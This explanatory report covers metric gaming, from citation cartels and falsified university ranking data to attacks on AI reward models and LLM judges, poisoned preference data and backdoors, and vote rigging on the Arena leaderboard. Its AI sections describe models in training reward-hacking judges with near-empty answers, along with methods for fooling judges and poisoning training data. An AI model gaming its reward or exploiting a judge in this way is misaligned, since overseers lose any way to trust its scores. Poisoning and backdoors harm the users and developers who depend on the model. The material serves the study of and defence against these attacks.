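Reporting guidelines are useful, and one Stanford researcher told Retraction Watch that he supported asking authors to cite them, because rankings could easily exclude those citations. But a compulsory citation doesn't show whether the author found the paper helpful. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from this group of journals a week after the article appeared, and that their publisher, Wolters Kluwer, has since dropped some of the requirements.

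### Citation cartels

A journal that cites itself too often is easy to spot, so some journals get their citations from each other. Clarivate calls this citation stacking, and the journals involved are informally called a citation cartel. In 2012 the publishing analyst Phil Davis described a review article in *Medical Science Monitor* with 490 references. Of these, 445 were to papers that *Cell Transplantation* had published in 2008 or 2009, the two years that counted towards its 2010 impact factor. Another 44 were to papers published in *Medical Science Monitor* itself in the same two years. Three of the review's four authors sat on the editorial board of *Cell Transplantation*. Both journals lost their impact factors later that year.

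Software can search for such arrangements by comparing how often two journals cite each other with how often they normally would. If journal A makes 2,000 citations to its field in a year, and journal B normally receives 2% of the field's citations, A would be expected to cite B about 40 times, so 300 citations would stand out. In 2021 Sadamori Kojaku, Giacomo Livan and Naoki Masuda published CIDRE, a program that makes this comparison, adjusting for each journal's size and research community, and looks for groups whose members exchange far more citations than expected. It detected more than half of the journals that had been suspended for anomalous citations, either in the year of their suspension or earlier.

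Clarivate also checks whether the citations are concentrated on papers from the two years that count toward the impact factor, since honest authors have little reason to prefer papers of exactly that age. In Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025), one crop science journal supplied 31% of the citations in another's impact factor, and 83% of its citations to that journal were to papers from those two years.

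Even so, concentrated citations can have innocent causes. If a subject has only five journals, its researchers will mostly cite those five, and a new method or a heated debate can produce a burst of references to recent papers. When Clarivate suppressed three economic history journals in 2018, The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, said the decision revealed more about Clarivate's methods than about manipulation. Clarivate says that it compares journals with others in their category and that suppressing one is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

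### Citations and papers for sale

Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi tested how easily a person could acquire citations. They invented a scientist, had ChatGPT write 20 papers under the scientist's name, and posted them on websites for unreviewed papers. Each paper cited the other 19, and Google Scholar, a search engine that also counts citations, credited the invented scientist with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. The team then bought 50 citations from a company for $300.

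Raising an h-index is cheap when citations cost $6 each. Someone with an h-index of 10 and at least 11 papers needs at most 21 more citations to reach 11, which would cost $126. The maximum applies when ten papers have exactly ten citations each and the eleventh has none.

Google Scholar includes almost anything that looks like a paper, but Web of Science selects its journals, so someone selling citations that count in Web of Science needs papers in those journals. Paper mills, businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell authorship of them, can provide these. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026 alone, amid suspicions of paper mill activity. The much larger journal *Heliyon* retracted more than 650 papers after an internal audit, and Clarivate then lifted a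 hold on indexing it, according to Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions*.

Since 2025, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers from the impact factor. This affected only 1% of journals in the first year. The change also misses many fake papers because they are retracted too late. An impact factor counts citations from a single year, and Clarivate excludes only papers retracted by the end of that year. *Bioengineered*, for example, was still retracting papers 17 months after Clarivate had removed it from Web of Science.

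### Clarivate's penalties

Clarivate withholds the impact factor of journals with distorted citations for a year. It also publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers, from which it excludes people with suspicious records. Retraction Watch (2024), Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025) and Clarivate give these figures:

| Year | Journals that lost their impact factor | Researchers excluded from the list |
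|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | about 300 |
| 2022 | 3 | 500 |
| 2023 | 4 | over 1,000 |
| 2024 | 17 | about 2,000 |
| 2025 | 20 | about 2,400 |

Clarivate penalised 33 journals in 2020, when it broadened its test for self-citation. The drop over the next two years could mean that editors stopped inflating self-citations, or that they learned how much they could get away with. Part of the rise in 2024 came from Clarivate adding 7,200 journals to the report. The 16 journals suppressed for self-citation in 2025 each supplied between 49% and 92% of their own citations. In the example above, the editorial supplied 50 of the journal's 250 citations, or 20%.

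Exclusions of researchers are harder to interpret, because Clarivate has also tightened its rules. It looks for people who publish several papers a week, cite themselves excessively or get more than half their citations from co-authors. It dropped mathematics from the list in 2023 and 2024, because mathematicians cite so few papers that a small group of colleagues can push each other to the top. The subject returned in 2025, after analysts began screening its papers in advance.

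The 2026 list, published in November, names 6,802 people. According to Clarivate's *2026 Analysis* (2026), the limit on how much a person may publish now varies by field, which let in more researchers in clinical medicine, where people typically publish a lot. Some of the researchers a uniform limit would have excluded were probably publishing a normal amount for their field.

### Paying researchers to change their address

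Universities care about this list because the Academic Ranking of World Universities, often called the Shanghai ranking, uses it. A university's number of highly cited researchers makes up 20% of its score. Papers in *Nature* and *Science*, the total number of indexed papers, and prizes won by staff also count for 20% each, while prizes won by alumni and performance relative to size count for 10% each. Winning a Nobel Prize takes decades, but a university can add a highly cited researcher by persuading one to list a new affiliation.

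In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering researchers on the highly cited list about $72,000 a year to become part-time professors. They had to add the university to their entry on the list and spend only a few weeks a year on campus. Some said they did real work there, and visiting professors can help a young university, but most of their research still took place elsewhere.

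The Shanghai ranking now counts only a researcher's main affiliation, so universities benefit from being named as the main one. In 2023 the Spanish newspaper El País reported that some scientists with full-time jobs in Spain were naming Saudi universities as their main employer. The number of Saudi-affiliated researchers on Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers fell sharply in 2023, according to the Wikipedia article *Highly Cited Researchers*. According to Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), the company now defines the main affiliation as the place where a researcher normally lives, holds a permanent post and does most of their work, and often asks institutions to confirm it.

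### Columbia's class sizes and Temple's test scores

The best-known American ranking, by U.S. News & World Report, relies more on figures about teaching and students. In its 2022 edition, the formula for national universities had these weights:

| Component | Weight | A way to raise it without teaching better |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation, retention, and graduates' debt | 40% | Admit students who would graduate anywhere |
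| Opinions of other universities' leaders | 20% | Send them brochures |
| Class sizes (8%) and other faculty resources (12%) | 20% | Cap as many classes as possible at 19 |
| Spending per student | 10% | Classify other costs as teaching |
| New students' test scores and school records | 7% | Give scholarships to high scorers |
| Share of alumni who donate | 3% | Ask for very small gifts |

Capping classes at 19 students worked because classes with fewer than 20 earned the most credit in the ranking. Suppose a college teaches 100 students in four classes of 25. If it moves them into three classes of 19 and one of 43, the share of small classes rises from zero to 75%. But 43 students are now in the large class, and the average student's class has grown from 25 students to about 29.

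That edition ranked Columbia University joint second. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, compared the data behind the rank with Columbia's public records. The university had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but he calculated from the course directory that the share was between 63% and 67%. Columbia also claimed to spend $3.1 billion a year on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined, and Thaddeus argued that this figure probably included the cost of treating hospital patients.

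In September Columbia admitted that some of its figures had been wrong and put the share of small classes at 57%, lower than even Thaddeus had estimated. U.S. News dropped the university to 18th that month. Because Columbia had not submitted new data, U.S. News used government statistics and its own opinion survey, so the fall of 16 places is only a rough guide to how much the false figures had raised its rank. In 2025 Columbia agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students.

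U.S. News ranked the online MBA at Temple University's business school in Philadelphia first in the country four years running. The school had reported that all new students had taken the GMAT, an admissions test, when only about a fifth had. The ranking gave less credit for test scores if too few students had taken the test. A jury convicted the former dean, Moshe Porat, of fraud in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. Prosecutors argued that the lie to U.S. News also defrauded paying students and donors, because he had used the rank to attract them.

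### What law schools did with real money

Columbia and Temple reported false data, which an audit can catch. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who interviewed law school deans, staff and students about the U.S. News rankings, found many tactics that an audit would not catch. Schools shifted scholarships from poorer applicants to those with high scores on the LSAT, the law admissions test. They spent heavily on brochures for the academics and lawyers who would rate them. Some moved applicants with low scores into part-time courses, whose students the formula did not count at the time, and some gave unemployed graduates temporary jobs so they would count as employed.

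All of these schools could have reported their numbers truthfully. Some of the spending may have helped students, for example by providing smaller classes or better careers advice. But much of it went into a contest that the schools could not all win. If one school uses a scholarship to lure a high scorer away from another, its median score may rise, but the country has no more good law students, and the money is no longer available to someone who needed it. Espeland and Sauder found that many deans disliked these choices but feared that a fall in rank would drive away applicants and donors.

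### The case for rankings

Defenders of rankings reply that an applicant can't visit every university or audit its statistics, and that graduation rates, debts and job prospects are worth knowing. A ranking also makes universities publish figures that outsiders can check, which is how Thaddeus found the errors. These are good reasons to publish the data, but weaker reasons to combine it using weights the magazine chose. An applicant who wants small classes gains little from a total score in which alumni donations can offset large classes.

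They can also argue that only a minority game these measures. Clarivate suppresses fewer than one journal in a thousand each year. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (Baas, 2025) found that only 3.3% of the scientists most cited over their whole careers had a retracted paper, and not every retraction involves misconduct. But these figures only include cases that somebody noticed. Gaming also seems to be more common near the top, where the rewards are greatest. In 2024 Clarivate excluded 23% of the candidates for its highly cited list, though many had merely published or cited in unusual ways.

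### Reform declarations and withdrawals

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, published in 2013, asks institutions not to use impact factors to judge individual researchers. Thousands of organisations have signed it, and Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2026* also says that journal scores are not meant for that purpose. Practice has changed more slowly. In 2019 Erin McKiernan and colleagues examined the promotion rules of American and Canadian universities and found that 40% of the research-intensive ones mentioned the impact factor or something similar, and that most of those supported its use.

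Some universities have stopped cooperating with rankings, but rankers can still list them using public data. Yale and Harvard law schools withdrew from the U.S. News ranking in November 2022, and dozens of others followed. U.S. News ranked them anyway, using data that law schools must publish, and Yale still came joint first. The boycott led U.S. News to give less weight to reputation and more to graduates' jobs and bar exam results. In 2023 it also removed class size and alumni donations from its main university ranking.

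Times Higher Education's world ranking relies on universities to submit data, so leaving it has more effect than leaving a ranking that doesn't need their data. Utrecht University left in 2023 and the University of Zurich in 2024, arguing that rankings reward quantity and encourage competition over cooperation. Both were already well known, whereas a new, little-known university has more to gain from a high rank and more to lose by leaving.

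## Inputs that fool reward models and AI judges

U.S. News publishes the weights in its formula, so a university can look up how much small classes count toward its ranking. Nobody writes down such weights for a reward model. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labeled with the answer a person preferred. The model learns to score any answer, and developers use those scores to train a chatbot.

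### How a reward model learns its scores

Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, turns the gap between them into a probability:

P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise this loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

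loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The same formula applies to every label, no matter who supplied it.

Suppose ten pairs in the data contain one answer that praises a certain soft drink and one that doesn't, and people preferred the praise in five of them. These pairs don't teach the reward model to give extra points for praise. An outsider then adds 40 pairs in which the praise always wins, so it now wins in 45 of 50. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the loss is lowest when praise is worth ln(45/5), or about 2.2 points. A million other pairs would make no difference in this simple case, because they contain no information about the drink.

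Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). False labels can affect this method too.

### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

An AI judge needs no special training. A developer gives a language model the grading criteria, the question, the text to grade and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, distinguish judges that score one text, compare two or rank several. Software then extracts the score or choice from the judge's reply. If the reply is simply yes or no, the verdict depends on a subtraction:

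F = the model's score for "No" as its next word − its score for "Yes"

The text passes if F is below zero. Any wording that lowers F helps, even if it has nothing to do with the question.

Judges also have known biases. The order of two texts can decide which one wins, so careful testers run each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. Long answers, lists and text from the judge's own model family tend to score too well.

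Outsiders can reach these scorers in three ways. They can submit text for scoring, as a job applicant does with a CV. They can also contribute to the public preference data that developers download, or click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer. A model in training can exploit the same flaws only if it happens to write something that triggers them.

### Near-empty answers marked correct

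Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known flaw in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. In a training run they investigated, a model had stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words announcing a solution. The judge kept marking these responses correct, although it had the right answer to compare them with.

The team then tried ten near-empty answers, such as punctuation marks and stock opening phrases, on questions from five benchmarks. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. Yet Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, so a developer who had checked only those would have had no warning. (Fixed answers that ignore the question can also do well on benchmarks, as "Gaming the public rankings of AI models" explains.)

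A judge may have many such flaws, and a model in training won't necessarily find the worst one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which it would exploit first from

rewarded answers per training step = N × p × a

where N is the number of answers the model writes per step, p is how often it writes a given pattern, and a is how often the judge accepts that pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the model writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 40% of the time earns about two rewards. One that the model writes 0.5% of the time earns only 1.2, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. In the main experiment, models exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and the formula picked the first one correctly every time. The acceptance rate alone picked it in six.

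In four more runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and each time the model exploited another. But the researchers had planted the patterns in the model's earlier training to make exploitation likely. The original model wrote such patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. One recent judge in the study, a 2026 Qwen model, accepted essentially only one of the 14 planted strings.

Outsiders can submit whatever they like instead of waiting for a model to produce a pattern by chance. This makes p equal to 1, so the judge's weakest point is the one that matters for them.

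### Replacing an answer or adding to it

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), accepted at NeurIPS 2026, describes an automated search for strings that fool a judge model. The program prompts the judge for the start of a solution, collects likely short continuations, puts each in place of the answer and keeps those that change the verdict from "No" to "Yes". Because the strings are likely text, a model in training might write them. The paper studies this threat and does not cover attacks by outsiders.

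The team tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the strings made the judge pass more than 90% of wrong answers. An answer counted as passed if any string in the pool worked, and one pool held 936 strings. The median single string worked about 30% of the time.

The strings did much worse when the researchers left the wrong solution in place and added the string to the end:

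| Judge | Wrong answers passed when a string replaces the answer | When a string follows a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 49–100% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69–100% | 27.5% |
| General-purpose Qwen and Gemma judges | 79–100% | at most 23% |
| Qwen2.5-RLVR and Master-RM | 2–11% | 0% |

The first column gives the range across the four question sets, and the second gives an average. For the general-purpose judges, the second test also used only the best 200 strings per set, which may explain part of the gap.

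The gap matters because the two tests apply to different situations. A model in training can reply with only the string, and if the judge rewards it, thousands of steps may pass before a person looks at the answer. An applicant or a student usually has to submit something that looks like a CV or an essay, in case a person reads it. The lower figures are a better guide to what an applicant or student could gain. A simple length check would stop most of the submissions behind the higher figures.

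### Changing the style to suit the judge

*Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) tests an outsider who can submit text and see the score but knows nothing about the judge's workings. Their program, BITE, starts from a good answer. In each round it picks one of eight kinds of style change, such as making the text longer or altering its tone, has a language model apply it, and submits the result. It gives priority to changes predicted to raise the score, with a bonus for those it has tried less often on similar text.

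With 25 submissions per question, BITE raised scores by one to two points on a nine-point scale. It worked on all five judges, including o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and even on factual questions. Some of the gain is luck, because keeping the best of 25 scores favors randomly high ones, but 25 rounds of general rewriting raised scores less, so luck can't explain the whole gain. A language model estimated that most of the rewritten answers kept over 90% of the original meaning, so raising their scores this way is gaming a judge that is supposed to grade content.

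A common defence, called style control, estimates how much of a score comes from features such as length and headings, then subtracts that amount. Style control hardly reduced BITE's gains.

Most outsiders don't get 25 tries. A company that screens CVs with an AI judge doesn't tell applicants their scores, so an applicant would have to practise on another judge and hope the same tricks work on the company's.

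### Do attacks transfer between judges?

Rewrites that BITE made for one judge often failed on another. Nearly all the judges gave higher scores to longer text and italics, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen model rewarded special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised them.

Prompt injection transfers between models better than BITE does. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that searches for the most effective injected text and succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. Between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks carried over from one open model to another. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026), which studies judges that handle images as well as text, reports that inputs altered to fool an open model also fooled commercial ones. Prompt injection probably transfers better because it exploits the tendency of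 all these models to follow instructions, whereas BITE exploits one model's preferences.

Strings that Li and colleagues found on one model sometimes worked on others. Those found on a small Llama model also worked on a reward model more than 20 times its size. With the strings, the larger model gave at least four points out of five to 80.9% of answers that people had rejected, compared with 37.7% without them. But another judge, General-Verifier, accepted fewer than 4% of wrong answers with strings found on other models.

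These results all come from laboratory tests. Some of the tests used commercial models as judges, but the researchers set up the judging themselves and did not attack a company's hiring or grading system. The clearest attempts outside the laboratory are the hidden instructions in research papers, described in "Papers written to sway AI peer reviewers".

### Poisoned preference data

An outsider who can add to a reward model's training data can create a flaw in the model instead of having to find one. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues tried to make a chatbot praise or criticise a target, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer. They added 3,500 preference pairs to a dataset of 349,000 built from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to another of 44,000.

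Before poisoning, a reward model trained on the smaller dataset preferred an answer praising the target to the one people had chosen in 31% of comparisons. Poisoning raised that share to 95%. For answers criticizing the target, the share rose from 14% to 80%. The model's accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%, so the usual check would not have revealed the poisoning. In most experiments, one round of training against the poisoned reward model was enough to double how often the chatbot produced what the attacker wanted. The false pairs closely resembled real ones and were hard to detect, but training the chatbot and the reward model on separate data weakened the attack.

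Other attacks plant a backdoor, which makes a chatbot misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tried to make chatbots answer harmful questions. They poisoned the example refusals that a chatbot learns from first, the preference pairs that come later, or both:

| Share poisoned | What the chatbot did when it saw the trigger |
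|---|---|
| 0.5% of refusals, then clean DPO | Almost always refused |
| 2% of DPO pairs only | Always complied |
| 0.5% of refusals and 1% of DPO pairs | Nearly always complied |
| 5% of reward-model pairs only | Rarely complied |
| 2% of refusals and 5% of reward-model pairs | Often complied |

A 5% share of bad reward-model pairs was harmful when an earlier stage had also been poisoned, even by someone else. A developer who tested each stage separately could miss this.

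The effect of poisoning depends on more than the share of data poisoned. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of DPO pairs produced the attacker's response only 30% of the time in one model and 7% in another. Both models ranked that response higher in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, but a model can prefer an answer to one alternative and still write something else. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), theoretical work suggests that an attacker may need to add many false pairs but only has to flip a few well-chosen labels. Outsiders can usually add pairs to a public dataset but can't edit other people's labels, so they are often limited to the harder method of adding pairs.

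### Poisoning a chatbot with upvotes

Ordinary users can react to a chatbot's answers but can't write them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can still use feedback to promote a false statement. The attacker asks the chatbot to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one whenever it appears. If the developer later trains on this feedback, the chatbot becomes more likely to make the false statement, even when it isn't asked to choose at random.

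The team invented an animal and made 200 of 2,000 training examples support its existence. In multiple-choice tests, the model then chose the false claim as much as 65% of the time, up from 5%. For fake financial news, adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. As in the soft drink example, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

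The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answers. At the poisoning levels above, it did not repeat the false claims about the animal or the news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated them 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to spread and appeared in 60% of the poisoned model's solutions, perhaps because the model could already write it.

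None of these poisoning studies attacked a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues used open models with 7 billion parameters and could not test the safeguards that companies apply to feedback. An obvious safeguard would be to limit how much one account's votes count. An attacker would then need fake identities, as sellers of fake reviews do.

### Training the scorer on its mistakes

Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, cut each down to its first sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong answers and added them to a judge's training data. The new judge, Master-RM, accepted their ten near-empty answers only 0.1% of the time, and its agreement with human graders remained high. But it accepted between 2% and 10% of wrong answers when Li and colleagues tried new strings from their own search.

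To make other judges harder to fool, Li's team then trained them on strings from the search, mixed with correct answers and realistic wrong ones. When tested with strings found on other model families, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge passed 98.3% of wrong answers before this training and 0.4% after it.

They also used this judge to train a small model on maths problems, with ten runs for each version of the judge. They called a run collapsed if the judge marked at least 200 wrong answers correct. With the original judge, five of the ten runs on the MATH benchmark collapsed, as did three of ten on the easier GSM8K. No runs collapsed with the hardened judge. Most of the wrong answers that the original judge passed were empty.

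Hardening worked less well on Omni-Judge. The judge passed 30.4% of wrong answers with unfamiliar strings before hardening and 32.3% after. Most of the training strings were of two kinds, so it had learned little about the others. Giving nine kinds of string equal weight in training reduced the figure to 10.0%. Training on only five strings reduced it to 1.3%, but the judge then rejected about one in six correct answers.

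A judge can also reject strings known to fool judges and still fail in training. General-Verifier rejected nearly all of these strings, but all five training runs that used it collapsed. It was making up the missing answers to unfinished solutions and then marking those solutions correct.

### Attackers who adapt

A fair test of a hardened scorer lets the attacker try again after the hardening. Li and colleagues repeated their search on two hardened judges and found no string that worked. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored badly. These attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, sometimes with answers that had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. They added about 1,000 such answers to the training data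 as rejected examples and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, and a chatbot trained against the improved reward model took three times as long to begin exploiting the scores.

In both cases, the second attack used the same method as the first, but an outsider could switch methods. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found that training against one kind of attack, such as swapping words, often gives little protection against another, such as inserting an unrelated sentence. Training against several kinds together worked better. They also found that a scorer can look much more robust than it is if the test attack stops too soon.

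Using several scorers gives only limited protection. Suppose an attack fools one judge 70% of the time, and a second judge accepts 55% of the texts that fooled the first. Requiring both to agree lets 39% through. If each judge was fooled 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, 49% would get through. The second judge therefore adds some protection, but far less than one that the attack rarely fools. Bukharin and colleagues report that earlier work with groups of reward models slowed exploitation without preventing it. Asking one judge to reason aloud and vote five times is no substitute for using several judges. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, this lowered the large Qwen judge's acceptance of near-empty answers from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised a smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

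Filters work only if the attack looks unusual. Removing strings with special symbols or telltale labels cut the share of wrong answers that Omni-Judge accepted from 30.4% to 1.4%. The same filter cut the Qwen judge's share only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words fooled it too. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, 58.4% of the adaptive prompt injections still succeeded despite a check for improbable text.

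### Answers that a program can check

A program can grade a maths problem by comparing the final answer with the correct one. Persuasive wording has no effect on the result, and the program needs no preference labels that an outsider could poison. But it may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. On one benchmark of graded answers, a rule-based checker was right 67% of the time, compared with about 95% for the best AI judges. The checker that Lyu and colleagues used agreed with a human on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were correct answers that it had rejected.

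Developers can get some of the same protection by showing the AI judge only the response and the correct answer, without the question. This reduced the large Qwen judge's acceptance of near-empty answers on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On more open-ended reasoning questions, which judges often can't grade without seeing the question, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The method doesn't work for a CV or an essay, because there is no correct answer to compare it with.

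## Gaming the public rankings of AI models

Developers can score their own models in private, but customers and journalists compare models on public leaderboards that somebody else runs. A high rank is good advertising, so developers have much the same interest in their rank as hotels and universities do.

The best-known leaderboard, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It ranks models by public vote, and every major AI company uses it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. People also bet on Arena's ranking through prediction markets, such as the one shown in Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model on October 31*. A similar question about Anthropic in June 2026 drew $1.88 million in trades.

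### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. Its ratings use the Bradley-Terry formula from the previous section, in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

The simplest way to update a rating after a vote is the Elo method, which comes from chess:

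new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − P(A beats B))

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one vote can move a rating. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503 in the week to 22 November 2026. The formula gives Gemini a 53.4% chance of winning a battle between them. If Claude wins and K is 4, Claude gains 4 × 0.534, or about 2.1 points, and Gemini loses the same amount.

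Arena used this method at first but now fits all ratings to all votes at once, so a single vote has a much smaller effect. Even so, small changes can alter the order. In September the top two models had 1507 and 1505 points, with margins of error of five and four points, IT之家 reports. A two-point lead means winning 50.3% of battles. Models this close are best treated as tied, but only one can be advertised as first.

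### Rigging the vote

Arena keeps models anonymous to stop people from voting for a favourite, but in January 2025 two research teams showed how to identify them. One team's paper, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, reports that asking a model who it is usually works, but Arena discards votes when an answer names the model. The team instead collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple program to recognise a model by the words it used. With well-chosen prompts, the program identified most models with over 95% accuracy.

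The attacker submits one of these prompts repeatedly and votes only when the target appears. The team simulated this using about 1.7 million real votes, without touching the live site:

| Target's move | Votes needed | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Someone rigging votes spends most of the effort waiting for the target model to appear in a battle. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other battles too. Because Arena fits all the ratings together, a vote between two models can also affect a third. If the model just above the target loses to any other model, it may fall below the target. If a model that the target has often beaten starts winning, the target's earlier wins count for more.

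After 20,000 rigged votes, voting only for the target model raised it by four places on average. Rigging every battle raised it by about ten, and by at least five even when the target never appeared. Min and colleagues report that a few hundred votes can be enough to improve a model's rank, although most of their tests used 20,000. The target in their stress tests also started around 92nd of 129 models, and the other study found that low-ranked models generally take fewer votes to move.

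### What the defences cost an attacker

Both teams warned Arena in 2024, months before they published. The site already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it worked with the first team on adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop bots. That team expressed the manipulation cost as

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the detector

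where an action is a prompt or a vote. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the attacker pays only about $440 to build the detector. If each account may submit 100 prompts, moving the second-placed model to first takes 450 accounts.

Arena could also give less weight to votes on previously used prompts. The attacker would then need to train a detector for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each. Using a new prompt for each of the 45,000 submissions would cost $99,000, but an attacker who could safely reuse a prompt until the target model appeared would need only 696 prompts, for about $1,500. A developer promoting its own model can avoid this expense by keeping a record of everything the model writes and checking Arena's answers against it.

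Other defences screen for suspicious voters. A user who always favours one model stands out, but an attacker can look normal by voting in line with the public ranking in all other battles. The first team suggested publishing slightly altered ratings to expose anyone whose votes copied them, though honest readers would then see a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes in which a strong favourite lost, but their attack still raised the target model by more than six places.

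When the first study came out, Arena knew of no real attempts to rig its ranking. This is weak evidence that there were none, because a careful attacker would look like an ordinary visitor. Developers also had an easier way to raise a model's score that broke no rules.

### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Before releasing a model, a developer can have Arena's visitors test several versions under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Arena did not publish the scores of versions that a developer chose not to release. The researchers disclosed that many of them worked at Cohere, a competing developer whose models had appeared on the leaderboard.

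Choosing the best of several scores favours lucky ones. If a company submits 27 identical models and each rating has a 95% margin of error of 20 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the models' true level. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

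LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen how much the versions varied. LMArena estimated that picking the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive.

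LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but real differences between versions remain. A developer that tests 27 versions can still find the one that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers identify their best models. That is true if visitors' votes reflect what users need, but a version may also win votes with a style that adds little to its usefulness.

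Private testing also gives developers more of the public's prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI together received almost 40% of Arena's data, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download received 30% combined. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself.

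Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Under its policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena still allows several private versions and shares their results only with the developer. However, a privately tested model's public score now stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, which addresses a complaint that it had dropped 205 models without telling anyone.

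### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the LMArena leaderboard. Meta labelled it "Experimental" but did not make clear that it had customised this version to please voters, or that the downloadable model was different. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard's rules did not expressly forbid this. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

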